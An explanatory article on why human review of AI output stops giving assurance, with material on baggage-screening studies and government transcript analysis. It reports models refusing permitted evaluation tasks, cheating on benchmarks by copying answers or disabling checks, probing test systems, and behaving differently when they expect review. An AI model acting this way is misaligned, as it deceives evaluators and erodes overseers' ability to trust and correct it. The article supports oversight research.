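# Human review of AI output: when reading transcripts, red-teaming and sign-off stop giving assurance

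## Three review routines and what they assume

Human review of AI output means having people examine what an AI model has produced, or is about to do, so that they can stop a harmful result. Developers and the companies that deploy their models rely on it, both before release and while a model is in use. Legislators rely on it too. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow* that such provisions assume reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, however much there is.

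Deployed AI agents rely heavily on human review. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 74% depended primarily on human evaluation and 68% ran at most ten steps before an intervention. Whether human review gives assurance, meaning justified confidence that someone would catch a harmful output or action in time, depends on what the reviewers do and how much of it they can do.

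### What the reviewers do

A transcript is the full record of a model's run, including its messages, its tool calls and, if the developer keeps it, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Reviewers select transcripts at random or take ones that an automated filter has flagged. They read each one for conduct that the task did not call for, such as a fabricated result or an attempt to reach a system outside the test, and pass doubtful cases to a colleague. Confirmed cases go into a safety report or lead to a fix. Reviewers can establish what the model did in the runs they read, but they have to infer what it did in the rest.

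Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully, to find weaknesses before others do. The developer tells testers which harms to look for and gives them access to the model, sometimes without its usual safeguards. A tester writes a prompt or sets up a situation, reads the response, changes the approach and tries again. When an attack works, the developer changes the model or its filters, and the testers try the attack again. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the testers find nothing, there may still be weaknesses they missed with the access and time they had.

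A sign-off gate is a point at which work stops until a named person or body approves it. The approver receives the evidence and accepts it, refuses it or asks for more, and the decision is recorded. Gates range from a programmer clicking to let a coding agent run one command to a company's leadership deciding whether to release a model. Outside assessors sometimes contribute to the larger gates. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, carried out a risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that month. A gate is meant to establish that someone with authority found the evidence good enough before the work took effect. It produces no evidence of its own, so an executive who reads a ten-page summary of transcript findings and red-team results is depending on how much the transcript readers read and how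 hard the testers tried.

What a reviewer can catch depends on where in the process they review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the low-level commands that follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common classification in which a person is in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (watching and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting goals and reviewing aggregate results). Being in the loop gives the tightest control but, according to the same source, turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. A person over the loop can handle the volume but sees harm to individuals late.

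### Three assumptions and one product

All three routines assume that a person can read enough of the output, can judge what they read, and can act on the judgement before the harm is done. Each assumption corresponds to a quantity, and the quantities multiply:

chance of catching a fault in time = coverage × detection rate × chance that the response comes soon enough

Coverage is the share of a model's output that a person looks at. The detection rate is the chance that a person who looks at a faulty item recognises the fault. The last factor depends on how the response time, measured from a model's action to a human decision about it, compares with the time the harm takes to happen.

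Suppose reviewers read 2% of the output, recognise 70% of the faults they see, and respond soon enough in half of those cases. They then catch 0.7% of all faults in time (0.02 × 0.7 × 0.5). If the output grows eightfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, coverage drops to 0.25% and the share of faults they catch in time drops to 0.0875%. Even if reviewers recognised every fault they saw and responded instantly, they would catch only 2% of faults in the first case and 0.25% in the second, because they can't catch faults in output they don't read.

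The formula assumes that the reviewed items are a random selection. If a filter flags suspicious items well, reviewers can read a far larger share of the faulty items than of all items, and the formula should use the share of faulty items. The formula also fits red-teaming only loosely, because coverage in red-teaming would be the share of all possible ways to provoke harm that the testers tried, and nobody knows how many ways there are.

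The decline is hard to notice because the office records stay the same. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are faulty. Reviewers open 200 outputs, find two of the 100 faults among them on average, and stop an average of 0.7 faults in time. If the total grows to 80,000 outputs and reviewers still open 200, they sign the same number of forms and stop the same number of faults. But there are now 800 faults, and the number that slip through has risen from about 99 to about 799. The number of faults caught, which a manager might have taken for a measure of quality, has not changed. Naito makes the general point that institutions observe, and respond to, only the errors that review detects.

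### How much a person can read

Reading speed limits how many transcripts a person can review. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have faster "gears", apart from scanning a text, which is a different activity. At 238 words a minute, a person reads about 14,300 words an hour, or 86,000 in six uninterrupted hours. A hypothetical 20,000-word transcript would take 84 minutes, and a thousand of them would take one reader about 233 six-hour days. These figures underestimate review time, because transcripts contain code and machine output as well as prose, and because deciding whether something in a passage is wrong takes more work than reading it.

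Coverage, error detection and response time all depend on the same reviewer hours. A team can read faster to cover more drafts, but it will catch fewer errors, and reading more slowly to catch them delays its responses. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this tradeoff for reviewers working through a queue of AI drafts. The first minutes spent on a draft remove the easiest errors and later minutes remove fewer, while every extra minute delays all the drafts waiting behind it. Careful reading therefore causes the most delay when the queue is longest. This is a mathematical model, not a measurement of real offices, but the tradeoff is hard to avoid.

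Models with nearly the same accuracy can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target of 76%.

Reviewers who cannot read everything can use a random sample to set an upper limit on the fault rate. If the true share of faulty items is p, the chance that n random items contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So when n random items show no fault, reviewers can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 200 clean transcripts, that limit is 1.5%. To lower it to one in 10,000, reviewers need 30,000 clean transcripts, which at 20,000 words each would take about thirty people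 a year to read. This holds only if reviewers recognise every fault. If they recognise 70%, the limit rises to about 3/(0.7n), or 2.1% for 200 clean transcripts.

The rule does not depend on the total number of outputs, provided that number is large compared with the sample. A sample of 200 measures the fault rate of 80,000 outputs as well as it measures that of 10,000. Reviewers can therefore still use sampling to measure how often a model misbehaves when there are too many outputs for sampling to intercept the misbehaviour. A known rate may be all a developer needs when a fault does small amounts of damage spread over many cases, but a rate below 1.5% gives little assurance when a single occurrence would be a catastrophe.

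### Whether the reader can judge it

Organisations often assume a detection rate without measuring it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured it for short Python programming tasks, which 36 people completed with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct. In others it contained either a defect that made the supplied checks fail or a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), with rates ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

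Participants were usually confident even when they failed, rating their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Time was a better indicator, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. They also seemed to lose alertness quickly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. The participants were aged 19 to 35 and mostly intermediate programmers (the seven advanced ones resolved 57%), so the 39% should not be applied to a professional review team. The confidence finding is harder to set aside, because asking reviewers whether they are sure is easy and organisations will be tempted to do it.

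A planted-fault test gives a better answer. Someone slips a known fault into the reviewers' normal work and records whether they find it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend such tests in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report written for the Australian government. For cases from real operations, they also recommend establishing the right answer with ample time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under their ordinary load. The difference estimates how much the load reduces what reviewers catch.

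A detection rate holds for a given kind of work, and the most important difference between kinds is how the work compares with the reviewer's own ability. The following four levels are a working scale for comparing cases, drawn up for that purpose and not an established classification:

1. Work the reviewer could have done. A competent programmer reads a routine function, or an editor reads a summary of a short document. The reviewer can redo the work and compare.
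2. Work the reviewer can only check. A mathematician follows, line by line, a proof that she would not have found.
3. Work that a person can check only with tools or formal proof. The reviewer's task shifts to deciding whether the tool tested the right thing, or whether the formal statement means what it should.
4. Work shaped by a model that expects review. This is where evaluation awareness comes in, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

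Even quite simple work can belong to the fourth level, so it is not strictly a step up from the third. It comes last because it does the most damage. If a model behaves differently when it expects its output to be read, the outputs people read are no longer a fair sample of the ones they do not, and neither the rule of three nor a planted-fault test fixes that. Reading the chain of thought helps only in part. Reid and colleagues call it one of the best tools for spotting misalignment, but warn that the written reasoning can differ from the strategy the model acts on.

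### How long the tasks have become

Time horizon is one measure of how difficult the work has become. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, records which tasks the model completes, and fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success for each human duration. The 50% time horizon is the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter.

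METR's current tasks can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it evaluated in March 2026, is "at least 16 hours", and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates below that limit still depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a revised set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The tasks are also mostly software work, where a program can often verify the result. Reid and colleagues observe that legal work has no such check and needs a qualified practitioner's assessment.

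Redoing a task at the 16-hour horizon, the natural review method at the first level, would take a reviewer two working days. By definition, the model fails about half the tasks at its 50% horizon, so the reviewer has to tell good work from bad when both are common. On much shorter tasks failures are rare, and people tend to miss rare faults, as they do in airport baggage screening.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, reports tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model without any written reasoning. It estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time, at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model nearly reached the test's ceiling. The same group had earlier predicted a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the estimate is roughly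 right, a model can do thinking that would take a person 15 minutes and leave no reasoning in the transcript for a reviewer to read.

### Acting before the harm

The third assumption is that review is fast enough to prevent harm. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Two hours is quick by the usual standards of corporate incident handling, but the data had already been exposed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models that went back to April. Agents are also becoming able to take more consequential actions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

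In principle, a gate removes the problem of response time, since nothing happens until someone approves. But the work has to wait, and a long queue puts pressure on the approver to stop reading. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines verification as a human expert's ability to measure the truth of an output within an acceptable delay. It also includes a budget, beyond which checking the task is no longer worthwhile. An approver can also have the power to intervene without knowing when to use it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) states that regulation "cannot guarantee that the person intervening can still tell whether intervention is warranted".

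### When inflow exceeds capacity

Several papers from 2026 explain how human review becomes nominal, meaning that people still carry it out and record it, but it no longer has a useful chance of catching a fault. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, starts from three premises: legal liability stays with people, people can scrutinise only so much text, and economic pressure drives AI output past that limit. In this account, oversight becomes nominal once output exceeds the limit.

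In the later paper Naito states this as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only while V × L ≤ C. If the load V × L grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, whatever the initial slack. Extra staff delay this surprisingly little. With load growing at 30% a year and capacity otherwise fixed, doubling capacity postpones that point by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. If load grew eightfold in a year, as in the earlier example, doubling the staff would postpone it by four months.

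According to Naito, reviewers go on approving and reporting throughput after the crossing as they did before, and the institution appears from outside to function. The closest thing to direct evidence is a study of patent examiners by Frakes and Wasserman, which Naito cites. Examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents of lower average validity. Reid and colleagues describe the same condition, which they call oversight saturation, among people who supervise AI agents. They say that reviewers come to trust the output too much, that repeated requests wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex, and that this condition can be present long before any particular failure gets through.

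Naito argues that more accurate models won't necessarily reduce harmful approvals, because the number of applications may also grow. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. They would fall if the error rate dropped to a quarter of its original level, so the result depends on whether applications grow faster than the error rate falls. The paper offers its inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Naito also limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit, such as patents, courts and peer review. Unlike a patent office, an AI developer decides how many runs to start and could start fewer, although competition makes that unattractive.

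The more serious objection is that AI could check AI. Naito replies that someone must verify the checker, which returns the work to people. This seems too quick, because the number of planted faults needed to verify a checker depends on the precision wanted and hardly at all on the volume of traffic, for the same reason that the rule of three doesn't depend on the size of the output. Naito's reply is stronger at the fourth level, where a model may behave differently in tests than outside them. Automated checkers also produce alerts that someone has to review. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

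Capacity may also shrink with use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended reliance on AI erodes the attention and expertise that oversight requires, so C falls while V rises. Their position paper draws much of its support from older research on automation and early studies of people who write or program with AI. It remains unclear how much this affects working review teams. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on human oversight of these systems either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is conceptual.

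Reid and colleagues propose that an organisation set in advance a maximum load per reviewer for each class of risk. It would also keep a running record of how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the system and how many planted faults they catch. When the load passes the limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

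## Airport baggage screening, a human check that is measured

Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons that are almost never there. Like people who read transcripts, they see mostly harmless items, and a single miss can do great harm. Airports also measure how well the officers do, by inserting fictional weapons into the images of real bags. These tests give figures for the detection rate, the factor in the catching formula whose value organisations tend to assume.

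### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 observers to look for tools among other objects, a task loosely modelled on baggage screening. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that was not there. When one display in a hundred contained a tool, someone who always answered "no tool" would have been right 99% of the time, so high overall accuracy does not show that a search works.

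Wolfe and colleagues attributed the rise to haste. After a long run of correct "no" answers, observers gave up on each display sooner, eventually spending less time on it than they needed on average to find a tool.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, thought that many of these misses were mistaken key presses. They repeated the experiment with 20 people and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. Without the key, misses rose from 10% to 19% to 31% as the share of displays with a tool fell from 50% to 10% to 2%. With it, misses were 4%, 10% and 10%. People had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not raise the error rate when searchers can correct themselves. That conclusion is strong given that only ten people had the key and their misses still more than doubled,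 although the rise was not statistically significant.

Later attempts to slow people down are further evidence that haste is not the whole explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed remedies, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

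Slips of the hand should matter little to someone reading a transcript, who can scroll back. Radiologists are a closer comparison than baggage screeners because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service, over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. According to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011), the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session. Both readings used the same images, so the difficulty of the images cannot explain the gap.

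Some medical studies have found no such effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite one by Gur and colleagues from 2003, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports a search task in which rarity made no difference even to novices. Becker and colleagues, though, cite an experiment in which US airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare, so professional training doesn't reliably prevent the effect. The size of the effect evidently depends on the task, so the 30% from a laboratory or a hospital can't be applied to transcripts.

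Researchers at Duke University analysed over 20 million searches by players of a phone game called Airport Scanner. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags, and players found those only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. When an item appeared in more than 1% of bags, they found it 92% of the time. Half of all the searches contained something to find (Medical Xpress, 2013), so the players were not searching long runs of empty bags. They missed particular items because those items were rare, though some may also have been harder to recognise. By analogy, a reviewer who finds fabricated results every day could still overlook a kind of misconduct that occurs once in a thousand runs.

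### Long sessions

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts. In his best-known test, people typically spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small jumps and reporting the occasional double jump. They detected fewer after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a memo asking reviewers to stay alert may be a poor main safeguard.

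Psychologists still dispute why detections fall. Signal detection theory, the usual framework, separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the impressions that targets and non-targets make on the observer. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports a target. Detections fall if sensitivity drops or the criterion rises, and early experiments found evidence for each. Klein and Feltmate add that observers may stop attending for part of a session, which would produce data much like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a higher criterion. Asking a tired reviewer to pass on every faint doubt could recover some misses caused by a higher criterion, but none from pages the reviewer did not take in.

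European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray image before a break or another task. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) describe the limit as a precaution without clear evidence, and found no decline over 60 minutes of simulated screening, with or without breaks. But in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 projected test images seen by 1,482 screeners during live work at a European airport. They found that detection fell as a session went on, and fell faster when screeners had more bags to inspect per minute.

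But the decline was small. In their model, an increase of one standard deviation in time on task lowers the odds of a hit by about 2.5%, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point for a screener who finds 90% of the test images. Individual screeners differed much more than that. Latscha and colleagues left out sessions longer than 25 minutes, so their data don't cover what happens after Mackworth's half hour, and a person who reads transcripts all afternoon works well beyond that. An organisation whose review sessions are already short would gain more from finding out which reviewers detect faults well than from shortening the sessions further.

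### How Threat Image Projection works

The technology that produced these data is Threat Image Projection, or TIP. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how one European airport used it:

1. The X-ray machine holds a library of about 1,000 pictures of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items, with each item shown from four angles.
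2. As passengers' bags pass through, the system picks some at random and projects a picture from the library into the image of the bag, at a random position. Airports generally do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. The rate here was 2.9%.
3. The screener, who knows that these tests happen but not when, presses a button on suspecting a prohibited item.
4. The system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it, in case there is also a real threat. If it was not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.
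5. The system logs a hit or a miss. Airports often total these over six months, and EU rules prescribe extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

A screener who misses a projected item is also told. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that appears if the screener has not responded within a set time. This feedback is valuable because screeners otherwise get very little, and one who lets a real knife through will usually never hear about it.

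Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners over four years to learn how many a fair score requires. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required about 100 projections per screener when the average hit rate was below 90%. The usual recommendation is at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which required an average of 214 projections per screener.

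The average hit rate rose over the four years. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 projections, because most screeners were scoring near the top. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the pictures, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Any organisation that reuses planted faults will face the same doubt when scores rise.

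### Covert tests

To test whether TIP scores reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry such items through in their baggage. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better, but on average screeners found 79% of the items, which was lower than their hit rate on the projected images. An earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues suggests why, since screeners at an international airport considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. A 90% score on projected threats therefore does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real ones, though it can still help to compare screeners or spot a decline.

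Covert tests in the United States produced far worse results. In 2017 the House Homeland Security Committee heard that undercover officers had carried mock knives, guns and explosives through checkpoints undetected more than 70% of the time, according to IFSEC Global, a security trade publication. A similar investigation in 2015 had found a failure rate of 95%. The inspector general's eight recommendations are classified, so outsiders can't tell which weaknesses they addressed or check whether the changes worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners, but IFSEC Global describes tests of whole checkpoints, where a failure can also happen at the body scanner or in a pat-down.

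The two programmes tested different things, so 79% found in one and over 70% missed in the other does not show that European screeners are several times better. Detection rates depend heavily on how difficult the test is. In the statistical model that Buser and colleagues fitted, an average screener at the baseline checkpoint finds a gun about 82% of the time in the simplest covert tests and about 35% of the time in the most complex ones. Whoever sets the difficulty therefore largely determines the score, and an organisation that tests its own reviewers has an obvious reason to keep the tests easy.

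### What planted faults cannot show

A planted-fault test measures only how well people detect the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. A screener could get a perfect score by finding every gun, knife and bomb in the library and still fail to recognise a weapon whose design is not in it.

Planting targets can also change what people look for. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls and added extra displays with a known target. This raised detection of the rare real targets. When the students had to look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it was planted. Eye tracking showed that their eyes went more readily to items that resembled the frequently planted letter, but that they did not inspect more items. Planted faults could therefore raise reviewers' scores by making them better at finding the planted kinds, while leaving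 them no better, or possibly worse, at finding other faults.

Planting has a mixed record of improving detection, even for the kinds of target it covers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and these also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did no better than a second reader for each image. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. They recommend keeping covert tests for this reason and because TIP cannot test hand searches.

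### From bags to transcripts

As in baggage screening, people who read AI transcripts look for serious faults that are rare, sessions can be long, and reviewers seldom learn that they missed something. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues in effect tested, in a laboratory, whether people reviewing AI output caught planted faults, but it does not give a detection rate for review teams at work.

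Detection rates are much harder to measure for transcript reviewers than for baggage screeners because a transcript takes far longer to check than a bag. Screeners at the European airport saw an average of 345 projections in six months, at a rate of 2.9%, so they each checked almost 12,000 bags. At that rate, a transcript reviewer would have to read about 3,450 transcripts to meet 100 planted faults, which would take more than 800 six-hour days at 84 minutes per transcript. The organisation could plant faults more often, but faults would then no longer be rare and the test would overstate the reviewers' performance, as the session with many cancers did for the radiologists. It could instead pool the whole team's results, which would measure the team's performance but rarely identify its weak members. If the team finds 70 of 100 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its detection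 rate is about 61% to 79%. If it finds 21 of 30, the interval is about 54% to 86%.

Transcripts also have no equivalent of an airport's list of prohibited items. Whether a command is a fault depends on what the user asked for and what the model had permission to do, so whoever plants a fault must understand the task well enough to write a plausible wrong step. This is feasible for work the reviewers could have done themselves. When reviewers can check the work only with tools, the people planting faults may manage only crude ones, which would make the reviewers' score too high.

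Smugglers adapt to screeners, which is why airports pay people to imitate them, but the contents of a bag stay the same when an officer looks at them. A model that expects review may change its behavior. Faults planted by editing old transcripts would still contain the signs that reviewers look for, so reviewers could score well on them while missing most of what the model had concealed.

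## Reading the transcripts of safety tests

When developers and government institutes test what an AI agent can do, they usually report a pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent solved. This rate can understate the agent's ability if the agent refuses a task because of its safety training or fails because its tools are broken. It can also overstate that ability if the agent finds the answer online. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that agents with the same pass rate can also differ in how often they misreport their progress or take disruptive actions. Someone has to look at the transcripts to tell these cases apart.

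### A study of 6,390 transcripts

In 2025 AISI published an analysis of nine models from two developers. Each model had attempted each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. In these puzzles, known as capture-the-flag tasks, an agent has to break into a system or take a program apart to find a hidden string called the flag.

Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. If the average was 12,000, the whole set would be about 77 million words, and one person reading at ordinary speed for six hours a day would need about 895 days, or roughly four working years. This estimate may be too low, since AISI's shorter account describes many of the transcripts as "the length of an entire novel". At 80,000 words each, the reading would take almost 6,000 days.

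The researchers read only a small part of the set. They began with a sample of failed attempts from ten of the tasks and noted anything that suggested a bug or a model working below its ability. Model B4 kept refusing and typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags. Other models tried for a while and then gave up. Model A1 ended one attempt with a long letter of resignation that began "My dearest friend". Some models also made little use of their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

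AISI next used programs to describe all 6,390 transcripts by length, type of message and use of tools. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of B4's had close to 800. In those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 had called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Reviewers already knew from reading transcripts that B4 refused tasks, but they needed the count to learn how often. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had never tried.

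Finally, the researchers searched for particular statements. A keyword search found a standard refusal in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's. To find statements that a model can phrase in many ways, they asked another model, GPT-4.1, whether each message contained an equivalent of, for example, "The task can't be solved with the information provided". In three of the models, 20% to 60% of messages contained such a statement or a request for help. These scans covered only a subset of the tasks. Scanning 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so scanning the whole set for it would cost roughly £2,100, far less than four years of a reader's salary.

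The study had two weaknesses that matter for assurance. The researchers checked the AI scans only by looking at some of the results, and the transcripts they read first were all failures, so those transcripts could not have included a run that passed by cheating. The study worked well for B4 because the fault was so common. A random sample of ten B4 transcripts would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of the runs full of refusals.

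### Cheating in the American tests

Successful cheating is much rarer. In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on a search through the centre's old test transcripts. They counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the testers had built it. The model's intention did not matter, because any unintended solution spoils the measurement.

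CAISI reports that on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions, GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, found published walkthroughs online and copied the flag. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real faults in open-source software, o3 downloaded a later version of the software that already had the repair. Another model, o4-mini, was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a specific known vulnerability, for instance to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o sent the server endless random data until it stopped, instead of exploiting the vulnerability.

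Passes obtained by cheating made up at least 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts, 0.3% of those from SWE-bench Verified (counting both kinds of cheating) and 4.8% of those from CVE-Bench. Removing them would lower the average pass rates by the same number of percentage points. The effect was uneven. o4-mini gained five SWE-bench passes by gaming the tests, which added about one point to its score and nothing to its competitors'. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few badly built tasks. Cheating can inflate scores much more than this. CAISI's *Background* cites a finding by the evaluation company Scale AI that performance fell by about 15% when testers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

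A small random sample would probably have missed the SWE-bench cases. There were seven in about 2,490 transcripts, so a person who read 100 at random would have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing any of them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may not catch behaviour this infrequent. CAISI also had too many benchmarks and models for people to review every transcript, so it built a system of AI reviewers, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025).

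Each reviewer model received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric listed the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. It also had an "other" category for anything new. The reviewer returned the categories that applied, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI counted a case when the average confidence of several reviewers was at least 5.

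People then checked the flags. CAISI started with "overzealous" reviewer models, which might flag every internet search, because it is easier to discard false alarms than to find cases that none of them flagged. Staff used the message numbers to go straight to the suspicious passage, stored their verdicts for later tests of the system, and rewrote unclear rules where the reviewer models disagreed. They confirmed by hand every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This protects against false accusations but not missed cases, so the percentages are lower bounds.

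The reviewers also often flagged legitimate solutions to benchmark tasks until CAISI gave them the official solutions, which made them much more reliable. An agent's ordinary work for a customer doesn't come with official solutions.

CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. By 2026 Britain's AISI was measuring attempts too. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). Asking the models could not replace checking what they did, because they judged their own cheating to be wrong less than half the time and their chain of thought often did not mention it.

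AISI adds that its staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated in those results without being caught. It doesn't say how much of the transcripts they read. At 12,000 words each, the 475 runs of GPT-5.4 alone would take one person about 67 days to read. AISI warns that this checking delays its results and that faster releases may leave too little time for it.

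Reviewers usually start reading transcripts after a run is over, so they can correct a score but can't stop the agent. When one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, a security alert revealed the attempt. In July 2026, AISI's security team again uncovered unsanctioned actions, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, after noticing unusual data transfers.

### Inspect Scout and the joint guidance

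AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations have since agreed on a common procedure. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes it, with examples in Inspect Scout, a free tool that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. Scout runs "scanners", which are programs or AI prompts that look for one kind of event in each transcript. Meridian Labs says in *Inspect Scout* that the tool can detect refusals, badly configured test environments and evaluation awareness, among other things, and that it scales to thousands of transcripts.

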